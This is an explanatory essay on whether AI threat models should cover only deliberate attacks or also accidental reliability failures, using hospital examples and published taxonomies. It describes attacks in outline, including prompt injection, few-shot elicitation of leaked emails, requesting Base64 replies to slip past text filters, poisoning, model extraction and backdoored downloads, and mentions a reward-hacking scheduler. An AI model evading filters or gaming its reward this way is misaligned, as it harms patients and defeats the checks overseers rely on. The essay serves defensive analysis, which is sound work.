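# Whether AI security threat models should cover only attacks or reliability failures too

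## What threat models and reliability engineering each cover

A threat model is a structured account of what a system's owners want to protect, what could harm it and how, and what they will do about it. Security teams usually write one before a product goes live so that they can plan defences. Reliability engineering means making a system do its job under expected conditions, and measuring and reducing its failures. A team that builds an AI system needs both, and the two can overlap. A model that misreads a medical scan does the same damage whether or not somebody tricked it. Writers on AI security disagree about whether a threat model should cover failures that nobody caused on purpose. If it should not, wrong settings, badly written requirements and statistical mistakes belong to the reliability engineers.

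### What goes into a threat model

A threat model starts with the assets, which are whatever has value and needs protection, such as training data, the trained model, users' records and access keys. The adversary, or attacker, is a person or group that deliberately tries to make the system fail, leak or serve their ends. A useful threat model also states the adversary's capabilities, because a defence that stops a curious customer may not stop an employee. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, sorts attackers by what they know. A "black-box" attacker can only send queries and watch the responses, while a "white-box" attacker knows the algorithm or can read the model's source code. Entry points are the places where an adversary could get in or interfere, and together they form the attack surface. Countermeasures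 are the defences against each threat.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* pairs the threat model with a companion "trust model", which assigns a level of trust to each class of people around the system: data owners, system providers, consumers and outsiders. Including a trust model is a reminder that an attacker may be an insider.

*AI Threats*, a book chapter from No Starch Press, gives the example of a company that trains a model on images from outside sources and offers it to customers through a web server. The training images are an asset, and the outside sources are an entry point. The adversary is anyone who can plant images in those sources, and the threat is that doctored images teach the model to misclassify. The countermeasure is to check the images before training. The chapter describes threat modelling as a way to deal with threats "before attackers can exploit them",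 so its definition includes an attacker.

There are still few threat modeling methods made for AI. The ones that *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) surveys tie risks to what a team produces at each phase of a model's life, from requirements analysis to maintenance. A team that follows them will therefore look at its requirements documents, even if it is looking only for attacks.

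### What reliability engineering does

The usual definition of reliability, as given by arc42, a reference site on software quality, is the capability to perform specified functions, under specified conditions, for a specified period, without interruptions or failures. ISO/IEC (2014), the joint publishers of the ISO/IEC 27000 information security standard, define it more briefly as "consistent intended behaviour and results". A system that faithfully follows a bad specification can meet the first definition but not the second, because it performs its specified functions without behaving as anyone intended.

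Reliability engineers count failures, test, monitor and plan for recovery. If a system fails *k* times in *T* hours of operation, its failure rate is *k*/*T*, and the mean time between failures is *T*/*k*. Suppose a hospital runs a model that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, and the model goes down four times in 1,000 hours of operation. The failure rate is 0.004 per hour and the mean time between failures is 250 hours. If each repair takes two hours, the model is up for 250 of every 252 hours, or about 99.2% of the time.

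A model can run without interruption and still be wrong, so the hospital needs to track an error rate as well as uptime, say wrong readings per thousand scans, and keep measuring it after launch. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) explains why with the idea of concept drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because the world changes after it is trained. If the hospital buys a new scanner whose images look slightly different, wrong readings may increase without any attack. Testing the model on images from the new scanner could reveal the problem in advance. Monitoring, for instance by having radiologists re-read a weekly sample, would catch it afterwards. Recovery might mean sending every scan to a human until engineers have retrained the model.

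*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) says this attention to time separates AI reliability from other concerns about AI. It also lists adversarial attacks as a research topic in AI reliability, along with the effect of the training set and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, so reliability research also covers some of what threat models cover.

### Attacks on actors, data and models

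ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2018), a later edition of the 27000 standard, defines an attack as an attempt to "destroy, expose, alter, disable, steal" or gain unauthorised access to or make unauthorised use of an asset. A scanner fault that alters an image is not an attack under this definition because it involves no attempt.

An attack on actors targets the people who build, run or use a system. In a 2024 case that No Starch Press recounts, criminals set up a fake hotel, with a lobby and working room service, to compromise the Wi-Fi and reach guests' computers. One guest was the chief executive of a mining company. Almost a year later, the criminals had access to the executive's email and told the chief financial officer to wire them millions of dollars. No AI system was involved, but an engineer with credentials for a training pipeline could be targeted in the same way.

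An attack on data corrupts or steals the data a model learns from or processes. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a dataset used to predict doses of warfarin, an anticoagulant. The experimenters inserted malicious samples at a rate of 8%, which changed the recommended dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

An attack on a model targets the trained model itself, to copy it, extract secrets from it or cause it to make mistakes. In one example of copying, researchers reconstructed a model that rated people as good or bad credit risks. They did it in under ten minutes with 1,150 queries of the kind any customer could send.

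### Three kinds of failure without an attacker

Misconfiguration is a setting, permission or deployment choice that leaves sound software exposed or misbehaving. For example, an engineer pastes an access key into a training notebook, and a colleague later stores the notebook in a code repository that the company has left public. The software works as written. Anyone who finds the notebook can use the key, though perhaps nobody will.

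A weak requirement is a missing, vague or wrong statement of what a system must do or must never do. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a related failure, reward hacking, in which a system that learns by trial and error acts in unintended ways because its stated reward differs from what its designers meant. For example, if a hospital rewards a scheduling system for short queues but specifies nothing about cancelled appointments, the system may cancel appointments to shorten the queues. Reliability engineers can reasonably treat this kind of failure as part of their field. Software does not wear out, as arc42 notes, so its unreliability must come from faults in requirements, design or implementation, or from a change in its surroundings.

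Statistical mishandling is a mistake in sampling, labelling, training, testing, setting thresholds or interpreting results that makes a model's measured quality misleading or its behaviour wrong. Suppose a team tests its X-ray model only on clean images from one hospital, reports 97% accuracy, and sells it to clinics with older machines. The figure is accurate for the test images but of little use for predicting how well the model will work in those clinics. Similar errors can easily occur during data preparation. The threat model in the chapter *AI Threats* groups hidden errors from careless data cleaning with deliberate poisoning, under the heading of data attacks.

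How an error arises can determine which of the three categories it belongs to. For example, a model's decision threshold is the score above which it classifies a scan as abnormal. Choosing that threshold from an unrepresentative sample is statistical mishandling, whereas typing the wrong value into the live system is misconfiguration.

### Two definitions of integrity

Security specialists usually define their field by confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people or processes, and availability means that authorised ones can access and use it on demand. Sources largely agree on these two definitions but differ on what integrity means.

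*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses the ISO/IEC 27000 definition of integrity, which describes a result, the "property of accuracy and completeness". Siva Kumar and colleagues instead define integrity by who may change the machine-learning system, as the assurance that it "can be modified only by authorized parties".

A worn scanner gives the hospital's X-ray model a grainy image of a healthy chest, and the model classifies it as abnormal. Under the ISO/IEC wording, integrity is lost because the reading is inaccurate, whatever the cause. Under the other wording, integrity is unaffected because nobody modified the system. The table applies both wordings to this case and three others.

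| What happens | Integrity lost under the ISO/IEC wording? | Integrity lost under the wording of Siva Kumar and colleagues? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider rewrites the model's stored parameters | Yes | Yes |
| An outsider adds noise to an X-ray and the model misreads it | Yes | No, although they list this as an integrity attack |
| A worn scanner adds the noise and the model misreads the X-ray | Yes | No |
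| An authorised engineer mislabels training images by accident | Yes | No |

The second row does not fit the narrower definition well. Siva Kumar and colleagues say that an attacker who submits a doctored image breaks no access rule and queries the system just as a legitimate user would. The attacker changes the input, not the system, yet they classify the attack under integrity. They classify a model's failure on ordinary noise as an unintended failure, and they do not ask which security property unintended failures compromise. Their classification therefore seems to depend more on whether there is an adversary than on the wording about modification.

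The broader ISO/IEC definition of integrity is also hard to apply, because it refers to "accuracy", which in machine learning usually means the share of predictions a model gets right. Hardly any useful model gets them all right, so on a literal reading almost every model would permanently lack integrity. "Accuracy" could instead mean that stored information matches what somebody recorded, in which case a bad prediction need not count as a loss of integrity. The five-word definition doesn't specify which meaning applies. Bieringer and colleagues don't fully adopt the broad reading either, since they hold that unethical uses of AI differ fundamentally from security incidents because no attacker is present.

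Other standards bodies have not settled the question. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than twenty definitions of *integrity* from different documents. One covers only the prevention of unauthorised modification. Another, from an older US Defense Department standard, requires that data match the source documents and have suffered no "accidental or malicious alteration or destruction". Under this middle position, an engineer who overwrites a patient file by mistake has damaged integrity, but a model that misreads an intact file arguably has not. A third, written for satellite navigation and similar services, defines integrity as a measure of trust in the correctness of the information, which is close to the ISO/IEC view.

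### Whether security includes reliability

Bieringer and colleagues list reliability as one of six properties that security preserves, and they credit the list to ISO/IEC 27000. If the standard did define security that way, the scope dispute would be nearly settled, because any failure to behave consistently as intended would be a security failure.

ISO/IEC's 2014 standard defines information security as "preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability of information". A note beneath the definition adds that reliability, authenticity, accountability and non-repudiation (the ability to prove who did what) "can also be involved". Organisations may therefore include reliability where it seems relevant, but the definition does not require it.

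Even the note about reliability now appears to have been dropped. ISO/IEC published a new edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in July and describes it as no longer a terminology document. The final draft, circulated in March, keeps the definition of integrity but omits both the note and the separate definition of reliability. The published text very probably matches the draft, because IsecT's commentary *ISO/IEC 27000* (2026) counts twelve defined terms in it, the same number as in the draft.

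The same standard's definition of "threat" still supports a wide scope. The 2014 edition defines a threat as the "potential cause of an unwanted incident", with no mention of intent, and ISO/IEC went on to name attack, error and nature as sources. The 2026 draft likewise lists human errors, fire and flood alongside espionage and sabotage. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines information security as protection against unauthorised disclosure, transfer, modification or destruction, "whether accidental or intentional". On these wordings, a threat does not need an adversary, but it must still endanger information.

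When the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, revised its *Cyber Lexicon* (2023), opinions differed on whether a "cyber incident" should include events that nobody caused maliciously. The Board kept the broad meaning, mainly because most financial authorities already used the term that way. Common usage is a sensible basis for a shared glossary, but it doesn't show which meaning helps engineers find more failures.

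### Three positions on scope

A security threat model with an attack-only scope covers only deliberate attacks, while one with an all-cause scope covers every cause of a security loss, deliberate or not. Joint analysis keeps security and reliability as separate disciplines but starts both from a shared analysis of possible losses.

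## The case for limiting threat models to attacks

The main argument for an attack-only scope is that attackers behave differently from faults. Unlike a worn scanner, an attacker may look for the weakest part of an X-ray model and try something new after engineers repair that part. Planning for attackers therefore requires assumptions and tests that reliability engineers have little use for, and a document covering both attacks and reliability failures might address neither well.

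### Random noise and a forger

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes AI safety from AI security by intent. It defines safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Safety in this sense includes reliability failures such as software bugs and specification errors, which an attack-only threat model leaves out. It also includes unfair bias and the long-term dangers of very capable AI.

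They illustrate the division with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message with a public formula. Bob runs the formula on what he receives and compares the two numbers. If noise has changed a character, the numbers will almost certainly differ. With a 32-bit checksum, a completely garbled message would pass about once in 4.3 billion times.

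Eve, a forger, can pass the same check every time. She changes "pay $100" to "pay $900", runs the public formula on the new message and attaches the result. A longer checksum wouldn't help, because Eve could calculate that too. Alice needs a message authentication code, whose formula also uses a secret key that only she and Bob know. Without the key, Eve can only guess the code, and her chance of guessing a 128-bit code is negligible.

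Good performance against noise can provide no evidence of security. An engineer could test the checksum on millions of randomly damaged messages and report an excellent detection rate without learning anything about whether it protects against Eve.

The example is weaker support for analysing the two problems separately. The authentication code detects noise as well as forgery, since random damage is no more likely than Eve to produce a valid code. If Alice had begun by asking how her message might change on the way, she would have found one tool that detects both kinds of change. She might still want an error-correcting code so that Bob can repair a damaged message instead of discarding it, but she could make that choice of tool after listing both dangers.

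### How an attacker changes the numbers

Suppose that one in 10,000 outputs of a hospital's chatbot is harmful, for instance because it reveals another patient's details. If each request has an independent chance *p* of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 ordinary requests, that is about 9.5%. Someone who wants a harmful output can raise the chance to about 99.3% just by sending 50,000 random requests.

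Attackers who can search for a harmful output need far fewer tries than users who choose requests at random. Suppose, as a simplification, that exactly one of 10,000 possible requests produces the harmful output. A user choosing at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it with each request. If each reply lets an attacker rule out half of the remaining candidates, the attacker can identify the right request after 14 tries, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384, and can send it on the fifteenth.

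Real systems rarely give such a clean signal, but many give some. Microsoft's guidance for its own engineers, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), describes attacks that recover private data by looking for the input that maximises the model's reported confidence. It also warns that some attackers can probe offline and leave no noticeable traffic on the real system. An attacker who has found the harmful request that way needs to send it only once.

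| Who sends the requests | Number of requests | Chance of at least one harmful output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary users | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| An attacker guessing at random | 50,000 | 99.3% |
| An attacker who can halve the candidates each time | 15 | 100% |
| An attacker who found the harmful request offline | 1 | 100% |

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is correct in every row, but it describes the mix of requests that ordinary users send, and the attacker sends a different mix. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, documented evidence and a stated operating envelope, which is the set of conditions under which the claim should hold. A hospital can ask its staff to stay within those conditions, but an attacker has a strong incentive to go outside them.

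Published test results for an early version of GPT-4 show how large the difference between ordinary use and attack can be. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) use them in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* to explain how their auditing firm, Eticas, grades a system. The testers put personal email addresses into the model's context and measured how often it disclosed them. With no special prompting it never did, so a test of ordinary use alone would have given it a perfect score. When the testers included one example of the model disclosing such data, the rate was 51%, and with three examples it was 84%. Eticas grades by the worst result because the average of the three rates, 45%, describes none of the conditions.

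Attacks and reliability failures also need different defences. Marshall and colleagues suggest enforcing a minimum time between requests, which seriously hinders an attacker who needs thousands of tries but does not protect a patient who gets a harmful answer to a single question.

Retraining the chatbot to fail once in 100,000 outputs would have roughly the opposite effect. Ordinary users would see a tenth as many harmful outputs, but an attacker whose request still worked would be unaffected. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, cites a theoretical finding that if a model has any probability of an undesired behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. The finding doesn't establish how hard that prompt is to find, and the taxonomy still recommends testing because it can make an attack require more resources than many attackers would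 commit. Even so, the finding suggests that lowering the average failure rate will not by itself stop a determined attacker.

Adding more checks has a similar limit. Suppose the hospital passes every reply through three filters that look for patients' details, and each filter misses 1% of the harmful replies. If the misses are independent, all three filters miss one harmful reply in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

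Suppose that all three filters read only plain text, and that one harmful reply in 1,000 happens to be in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Each filter can still have an overall miss rate of 1%, but at least one harmful reply in 1,000 now gets past all three. That is about a thousand times the calculated rate, even without an attack. An attacker who notices the gap can ask for every reply in Base64 and get all the harmful ones through.

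Reliability engineers also recognize the problem of shared weaknesses, which they call common-cause failure. An attacker does change how much such a weakness matters. In ordinary use, the harm it does is proportional to how often it comes up, but an attacker can trigger it deliberately, so its rarity offers almost no protection.

### Where published taxonomies draw the line

Microsoft published both a broad list and a narrow one in 2019. Siva Kumar and colleagues set out to "jointly tabulate" intentional and unintentional failures, partly because engineers, lawyers and policymakers had no common vocabulary for them. Their summary lists eleven kinds of attack and six kinds of unintended failure, including reward hacking, harmful side effects, changes in the environment, and testing under unrealistic conditions. The taxonomy records which of the three security properties each attack compromises,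 but for every unintended failure it records "Safety of the system".

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that this taxonomy covers accidental behaviour, but they restrict their companion guide on bug severity to intentional or malicious behaviour that would lead to a security incident or a fix. All nine rows in its table are attacks.

The restriction makes sense for Microsoft's responders, who use the guide to rank incoming security reports and need to decide quickly which ones call for a fix. A list of everything that could go wrong with a model would slow them down. The restriction is less useful for deciding what a team should consider while designing a system, when there are no reports to rank.

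Neither the taxonomy's summary nor the severity guide has a row for misconfiguration, but it does appear in the guide's example of an attack that reprograms a model for a purpose its creator never intended. The guide describes a facial recognition service whose weak access controls let outsiders build harmful apps on it, such as a deepfake generator. The weak controls may well have been an oversight, but they matter in the guide because outsiders exploit them.

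Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems has no row for misconfiguration, at least partly because the company's older, general rules already cover it. Microsoft (2023) announced the classification as an update to its existing rules for ranking vulnerabilities. The current version has a category for attackers who infer private information by querying a model. If the information leaks through a misconfigured storage account instead, Microsoft assesses the leak under the general rules.

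Unlike the 2019 guide, the current version also lists content problems, such as hate speech and unfair treatment of demographic groups, that may result from "system malfunctions or malicious use". Microsoft only decides whether such a report is in scope for investigation and gives it no severity rating. Still, people can now report certain harmful outputs through a security channel without showing that an attacker caused them. Microsoft's 2026 guidance on threat modelling goes further towards including failures without an attacker.

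Vassilev and colleagues are more explicit about scope in NIST's taxonomy. They exclude flaws in how a system is designed or built that make it fail when nobody is attacking it, for example by giving inaccurate results. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, for example whether the attacker controls some of the training data or can only send queries. It would be hard to apply to failures that involve no attacker, such as those caused by a worn-out scanner.

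However, the NIST taxonomy also leaves out attacks that resemble traditional cyberattacks, including those on the platforms that AI systems run on, because other taxonomies cover them. A criminal who steals a model by breaking into an ordinary server is an attacker, and any reasonable threat model would include the theft. The taxonomy therefore covers only the subject matter of one research field. It would be a mistake to cite it as NIST's view of everything a threat model should contain, or to treat its exclusion of inaccuracy as a finding that inaccuracy is irrelevant to security.

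Galdon Clavell and colleagues put intentional attacks under "Security and Misuse" in their taxonomy and unintentional failures under "Reliability", because "threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines". This fits their general rule of splitting a risk into two entries if assessing it would take two different methods, and merging two risks if auditors would always test them together. An auditor can then plan each entry as a single piece of work.

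The rule is good for dividing up labour, but it isn't a reason for a hospital to do only half of the work. Both categories belong to the same taxonomy, and the example audit of an autonomous vehicle includes both. The taxonomy doesn't separate them very strictly either. The email test appears under "Privacy and Confidentiality", where a single entry covers everything from ordinary prompting to strong adversarial pressure. If the auditors had recorded the 0% and the 84% in separate documents, it would have been harder to see how quickly the model's protection collapsed.

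### Whether different methods justify a narrower analysis

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives another reason to keep the methods apart, one that doesn't depend on intent. Safety engineers try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, whereas security engineers protect the system itself from outside harm, especially by hostile people. Khlaaf concludes that threat modelling is poorly suited to measuring the hazards an AI system creates. Security teams' scoring schemes are subjective, and some rate individual vulnerabilities when the danger lies in the design as a whole.

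Probably the best argument against extending threat models to reliability failures is that threat modeling is poorly suited to analyzing some of them. Suppose a model recommends too high a dose for patients with kidney disease because its developers never included kidney function among its inputs. A security team could write "wrong dose" in its threat model, but the usual questions about entry points and attackers' capabilities wouldn't help it find the cause or estimate how many patients are at risk. Clinicians and safety engineers have better methods for both.

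Khlaaf doesn't recommend leaving attacks and failures in unconnected documents, however. A threat can count as one type of hazard, so a safety assessment can often contain a threat model. The threat model then covers only attacks, while the wider assessment also covers failures such as the wrong dose.

Khlaaf also raises a problem for the comparison between noise and a forger. Hardware parts often fail at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, with a definite cause in the design, and recur whenever the same conditions do. Suppose the X-ray model misreads every scan that shows a particular pacemaker, and one patient in 10,000 has it. The overall error rate is 1 in 10,000, but a patient with the pacemaker who has ten scans gets ten wrong readings.

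For that patient, the formula for independent failures is as misleading as it would be for an attacker. The calculations above exaggerate the contrast somewhat because they compare an intelligent attacker with purely random accidents, whereas many machine learning accidents repeatedly affect the same unusual group of people. An analyst who searches for inputs that make a model fail may find both the pacemaker case and the prompt an attacker would choose.

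*AgentCrypt* (2025) shows how adversarial methods can apply where nobody is hostile. It proposes a security wrapper for AI agents that exchange private information, and analyses it by treating the agent as a "semi-malicious" adversary, which must follow the prescribed protocol but can choose the random numbers that determine the model's next word. The paper doesn't suppose that the model wants to leak anything. The analysis still has to cover the worst output the model could produce, and the paper argues that average benchmark results are not sufficient for uses such as healthcare and finance. A wrapper that holds up under this worst-case assumption protects against a bad output whether it came from an attack or from chance. Assuming the worst is therefore a reason for security specialists to use different methods, but those methods can be useful for accidents too.

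Considering attacks alone is risky because some defences can make a model less accurate. Vassilev and colleagues describe a trade-off between a model's accuracy, or average-case performance, and its robustness against attack, or worst-case performance. For example, suppose new training reduces the success rate of attacks on the hospital's X-ray model from 30% to 5%, but raises the error rate on ordinary scans from 2% to 3%. If the hospital reads 100,000 scans a year and faces 100 attempted attacks, the change prevents about 25 successful attacks and causes about 1,000 additional wrong readings. The change might still be worthwhile if the attacks are much more harmful than the errors, but a team that counts only attacks would overlook the additional errors. For this reason, the NIST taxonomy recommends evaluating such properties together whenever a new defence is proposed.

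Even without a trade-off, accidents can cause more harmful outputs than attacks do. A chatbot that gets a million requests a day and produces a harmful output for one in every 10,000 will produce about 100 a day with no attacker present. An attacker might cause only a few, but those would probably be more serious because an attacker can target a particular patient or the most sensitive records. Which problem deserves more attention depends on the system, and a team can't compare them if it analyzes only one.

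Following Qi and others, Lin and colleagues call for combining safety and security in one framework for managing risk, with tests for both kinds of problem and a shared process for responding to incidents. They also point out that each kind of problem can cause the other. A prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, can make a chatbot give dangerous advice, and a model that is too trusting by design is easier to manipulate. They make a good case for using the words "safety" and "security" carefully, but they don't use the distinction to argue that threat models should leave out failures.

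Microsoft's AI red team, which looks for weaknesses by acting as an adversary, has also broadened its scope. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team concentrated on security vulnerabilities and attacks on classical models when it started in 2018, and now uses one scheme to model a wide range of safety and security risks. One company's experience is limited evidence, but it counts against the worry that specialists in attacks can't work with a wider list of risks.

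### Attacks that look like ordinary use

The attack-only position also assumes that a team can tell which failures are attacks. For conventional break-ins, the evidence is often fairly clear, such as a stolen password or a user in a part of the system they have no permission to enter. Attacks on machine learning systems leave fewer such signs. Siva Kumar and colleagues mark seven of their eleven attacks as involving no violation of access rights in the traditional technical sense. These include doctoring the X-ray, contaminating training data, and copying a model through repeated queries. An ordinary user or contributor already has all the access these attacks require.

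One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Anyone with an account could influence what it said later, without special privileges. Some of the people who corrupted it may have wanted to sabotage the product, while others may have been joking or repeating what they had seen. The same messages would have had the same effect on Tay whatever the motive. A team could have avoided guessing at motives by asking what happens if Tay learns from offensive messages, rather than planning only for sabotage.

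Road signs provide a similar pair of examples. The severity guide includes an attacker shining coloured light on a stop sign so that a self-driving car doesn't recognise it. In discussing unrealistic testing, Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an argument that a sign knocked down by the wind is a more realistic danger than one subtly altered by an attacker. In both cases a car may drive through a junction without stopping. A map of known junctions would help in both, but an engineer who started from the attack might well choose a filter for coloured light, which would help only against the attacker.

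Evidence collected after the fact can be ambiguous too. Developers often download trained models from public repositories and check them against a published hash, a short code calculated from the file. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that one model in such a collection didn't match its published hash, and they take this as a sign of tampering. They may be right, but a maintainer who uploaded a new version and forgot to update the hash would have caused the same mismatch. Another 22 models had no published hash, so nobody could check them this way. The omission can be explained without an attacker, but it would have made an attack on those models much harder to notice.

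Defenders of an attack-only scope can reasonably reply that a threat model is mainly a planning document, so a team writing one doesn't have to work out what caused a past event. It only has to ask, for each possible failure, whether someone could cause it on purpose. This brings many apparent accidents within scope. If a grainy image makes the X-ray model report a disease, an attacker could add the grain deliberately. Someone could also ask for the encoded replies that the hospital's filters can't read. On this reading, the position leaves out only failures that nobody could cause deliberately or that nobody would have a reason to cause.

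But a team can ask that question only about failures it has already thought of, and it may find the grainy image as easily by testing old scanners as by imagining attackers. The reply also depends on someone else handling the remaining failures. A large company may have a reliability team that tests old scanners and monitors error rates. A small clinic that buys a model and commissions one security review probably doesn't, and an attack-only review would leave it with no plan for the more common failures. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge a related uncertainty at the end of their taxonomy, where they say organisations still need to identify whether AI security involves important considerations outside both adversarial machine learning and conventional cybersecurity.

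The Microsoft threat modelling guidance offers a practical way around part of this difficulty. It covers membership inference, an attack in which someone works out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Marshall and colleagues call this "a privacy issue, not a security issue" and leave the response to privacy specialists, but they keep it in the guidance because the two domains overlap. A security team could record an accidental failure in the same way and hand it to the reliability engineers without learning their methods. The guidance also tells reviewers to ask how they would know if a model's outputs were wrong without causing any reported errors, a question as useful for detecting a worn scanner as for detecting an attacker.

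## The case for including failures without an attacker

NIST's taxonomy of attacks leaves out accidental inaccuracy, but NIST's general security guidance is much broader. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), written mainly for US federal agencies, includes "purposeful attacks, environmental disruptions, human/machine errors, and structural failures" among the threats to information systems. The guide predates today's AI systems, but as of March 2026 NIST listed no later revision.

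One of its examples is a server that can go offline because of a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. Users lose access to the server in every case, but an attack-only threat model covers only the first two.

Counting only attacks can lead a team to undervalue a good defence. Suppose a hospital's server has two deliberate causes of outages, each taking it down once every five years, and three accidental causes, each taking it down once a year. If an outage costs $50,000, deliberate outages cost $20,000 a year and all outages together cost $170,000. A standby server that prevents nearly all of them for $60,000 a year is well worth buying, but a team that counts only attacks would turn it down.

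NIST defines a threat as any event that could do harm through unauthorised access, through the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or through denial of service. The definition limits the kind of loss but allows any cause, as an all-cause scope does. It clearly covers a technician deleting the hospital's scans by mistake. An X-ray model that misreads an intact scan fits less well, because nobody has destroyed, disclosed or modified anything.

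NIST also lets each organisation choose its scope. An assessment can cover every type of threat source, only adversaries, or only a narrower group such as trusted insiders. The guide shows how to assess attacks and accidents together but doesn't require it. Because the guide covers risk assessment in general, someone who thinks threat models should cover only attacks could still keep a narrower threat model within the wider assessment, as Khlaaf suggests.

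### How NIST rates attackers and accidents

NIST sorts threat sources into four types. The hospital examples in the table are illustrations.

| Threat source | What causes the harm | What the assessor rates | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | People, groups or states that try to exploit the organisation's dependence on computers | Capability, intent and targeting | A thief copies the X-ray model |
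| Accidental | Staff who make mistakes in their everyday work | Range of effects | An administrator gives every employee access to patients' scans |
| Structural | Equipment, software or environmental controls that age, run short of resources or meet conditions outside their expected range | Range of effects | A worn disk corrupts stored scans |
| Environmental | Disasters, and infrastructure failures outside the organisation's control | Range of effects | A flood destroys the server room |

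Intent doesn't separate the four types perfectly. NIST lists bombing as an environmental source, alongside floods and earthquakes, although a bomber means to do harm. This is presumably because a hospital prepares for a bombing in much the same way as for a fire.

The assessor rates each characteristic of a threat on a five-step scale from very low to very high. For an adversary, the characteristics are their skill and resources, how much damage they want to do, and how specifically they target the organisation. A mistake or a flood has no intent, so the assessor estimates how many of the organisation's computer resources it would affect and whether any are critical.

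Likelihood also has two scales. For an attack, the assessor judges how likely an adversary is to start it. For an accident, the assessor can instead rate how often it occurs. One to ten times a year is moderate, more than 100 times a year is very high, and less than once in ten years is very low. A single table then combines either rating with the chance that the event would do harm.

Suppose the hospital's administrators set permissions wrongly about three times a year, which is a moderate likelihood, and each mistake is highly likely to do harm. The table gives an overall likelihood of moderate. Suppose also that a thief has a low likelihood of trying to copy the model, but an attempt would be highly likely to do harm. The overall likelihood is again moderate, so the hospital can compare the two risks by their impact, even though it measured their likelihoods differently.

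NIST's approach answers part of the argument for an attack-only scope. Failure rates from ordinary use do not predict what an attacker will do, but NIST doesn't use them for that. Its guide also describes "threat shifting", in which adversaries respond to a defence by waiting, choosing another target, adding resources or changing their method. An assessor can account for these responses when considering a thief and ignore them when considering an administrator's mistake.

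However, the combined ranking is rough. An attack that is "somewhat likely" and an error that happens one to ten times a year both count as moderate, though there is no particular reason to think they are equally probable. NIST acknowledges that its likelihoods are scores based on evidence and judgement, not strict probabilities.

### The Berryville analysis of machine learning

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group, brought this broader approach to machine learning. Its co-founder, Gary McGraw, had spent much of his career on software security. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) looked for weaknesses in the design of a typical system. In *BIML Results*, the group notes that this kind of analysis is "sometimes called a threat model".

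The analysis starts from a diagram of a generic system, whereas an attack-based analysis would start from a list of attacks. The diagram has nine components, with arrows showing how information flows between them. The analysis lists what could go wrong in each component and suggests controls, then covers problems that arise across components. An engineer can apply it by matching the parts of a real system to the nine components. The analysis does this for Google's translation system, where the raw data includes Wikipedia articles, the datasets are pairs of sentences in two languages, and the outputs are translated sentences.

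The analysis identifies 78 risks. The table takes the count for each component from McGraw's *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (2022) and pairs one risk that involves an attacker with one that doesn't.

| Component | Risks | With an attacker | Without an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw data | 13 | Someone tampers with a public data source | A model's output finds its way back into its own training data |
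| Dataset assembly | 8 | Someone influences how engineers divide the data for training and testing | Conversion to a simpler text format strips the accents from Spanish |
| Datasets | 7 | Someone poisons the training set | The test data differ too much from later inputs |
| Learning algorithm | 11 | Someone gradually misleads a system that learns during use | Nobody can reproduce the reported results |
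| Evaluation | 7 | An earlier attack on the data distorts the evaluation | The model memorises its training data |
| Inputs | 5 | Someone submits a doctored input | Real inputs are too noisy to process |
| Model | 5 | A downloaded model contains hidden behaviour | A team reuses a model for a task it doesn't suit |
| Inference algorithm | 5 | Someone changes the settings after evaluation | A company relies on a model that nobody understands |
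| Outputs | 7 | Someone alters results on their way to the user | Users receive decisions with no explanation |
| Whole system | 10 | A malicious insider biases the training set | Frequent false alarms teach users to ignore the system |

McGraw and colleagues also ranked their top ten risks. They attribute some to attackers and others to design flaws, which well-meaning engineers introduce by mistake, and call the two kinds "both equally valid". They don't label each risk by kind, but reproducibility and overfitting, ranked seventh and eighth, fairly clearly belong with the design flaws.

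Poor reproducibility means other people can't repeat a reported result. Reports often omit important details, and training the same model on another graphics chip, even one with identical specifications, can produce very different results. Researchers also tend to adjust their own system until it beats an older one they haven't adjusted as carefully. A hospital might therefore buy an X-ray model because of a result it could never have reproduced, and trust the model too much.

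An overfitted model has learned its training examples so closely that it works almost like a lookup table. If it reads medical scans, it might get 99% of its training scans right but only 80% of new ones. Overfitting also makes some attacks easier and can expose training data, but a patient whose scan is misread is harmed even if nobody attacks the model and no data is exposed.

Another entry concerns metadata, meaning information about a file, such as the camera settings for a photograph. If the dog pictures are all high-resolution stock photos and the cat pictures are mostly Facebook memes, a model may learn to tell the photos apart without learning anything about the animals. An X-ray model could fail in the same way if most of the abnormal scans in its training data came from one machine.

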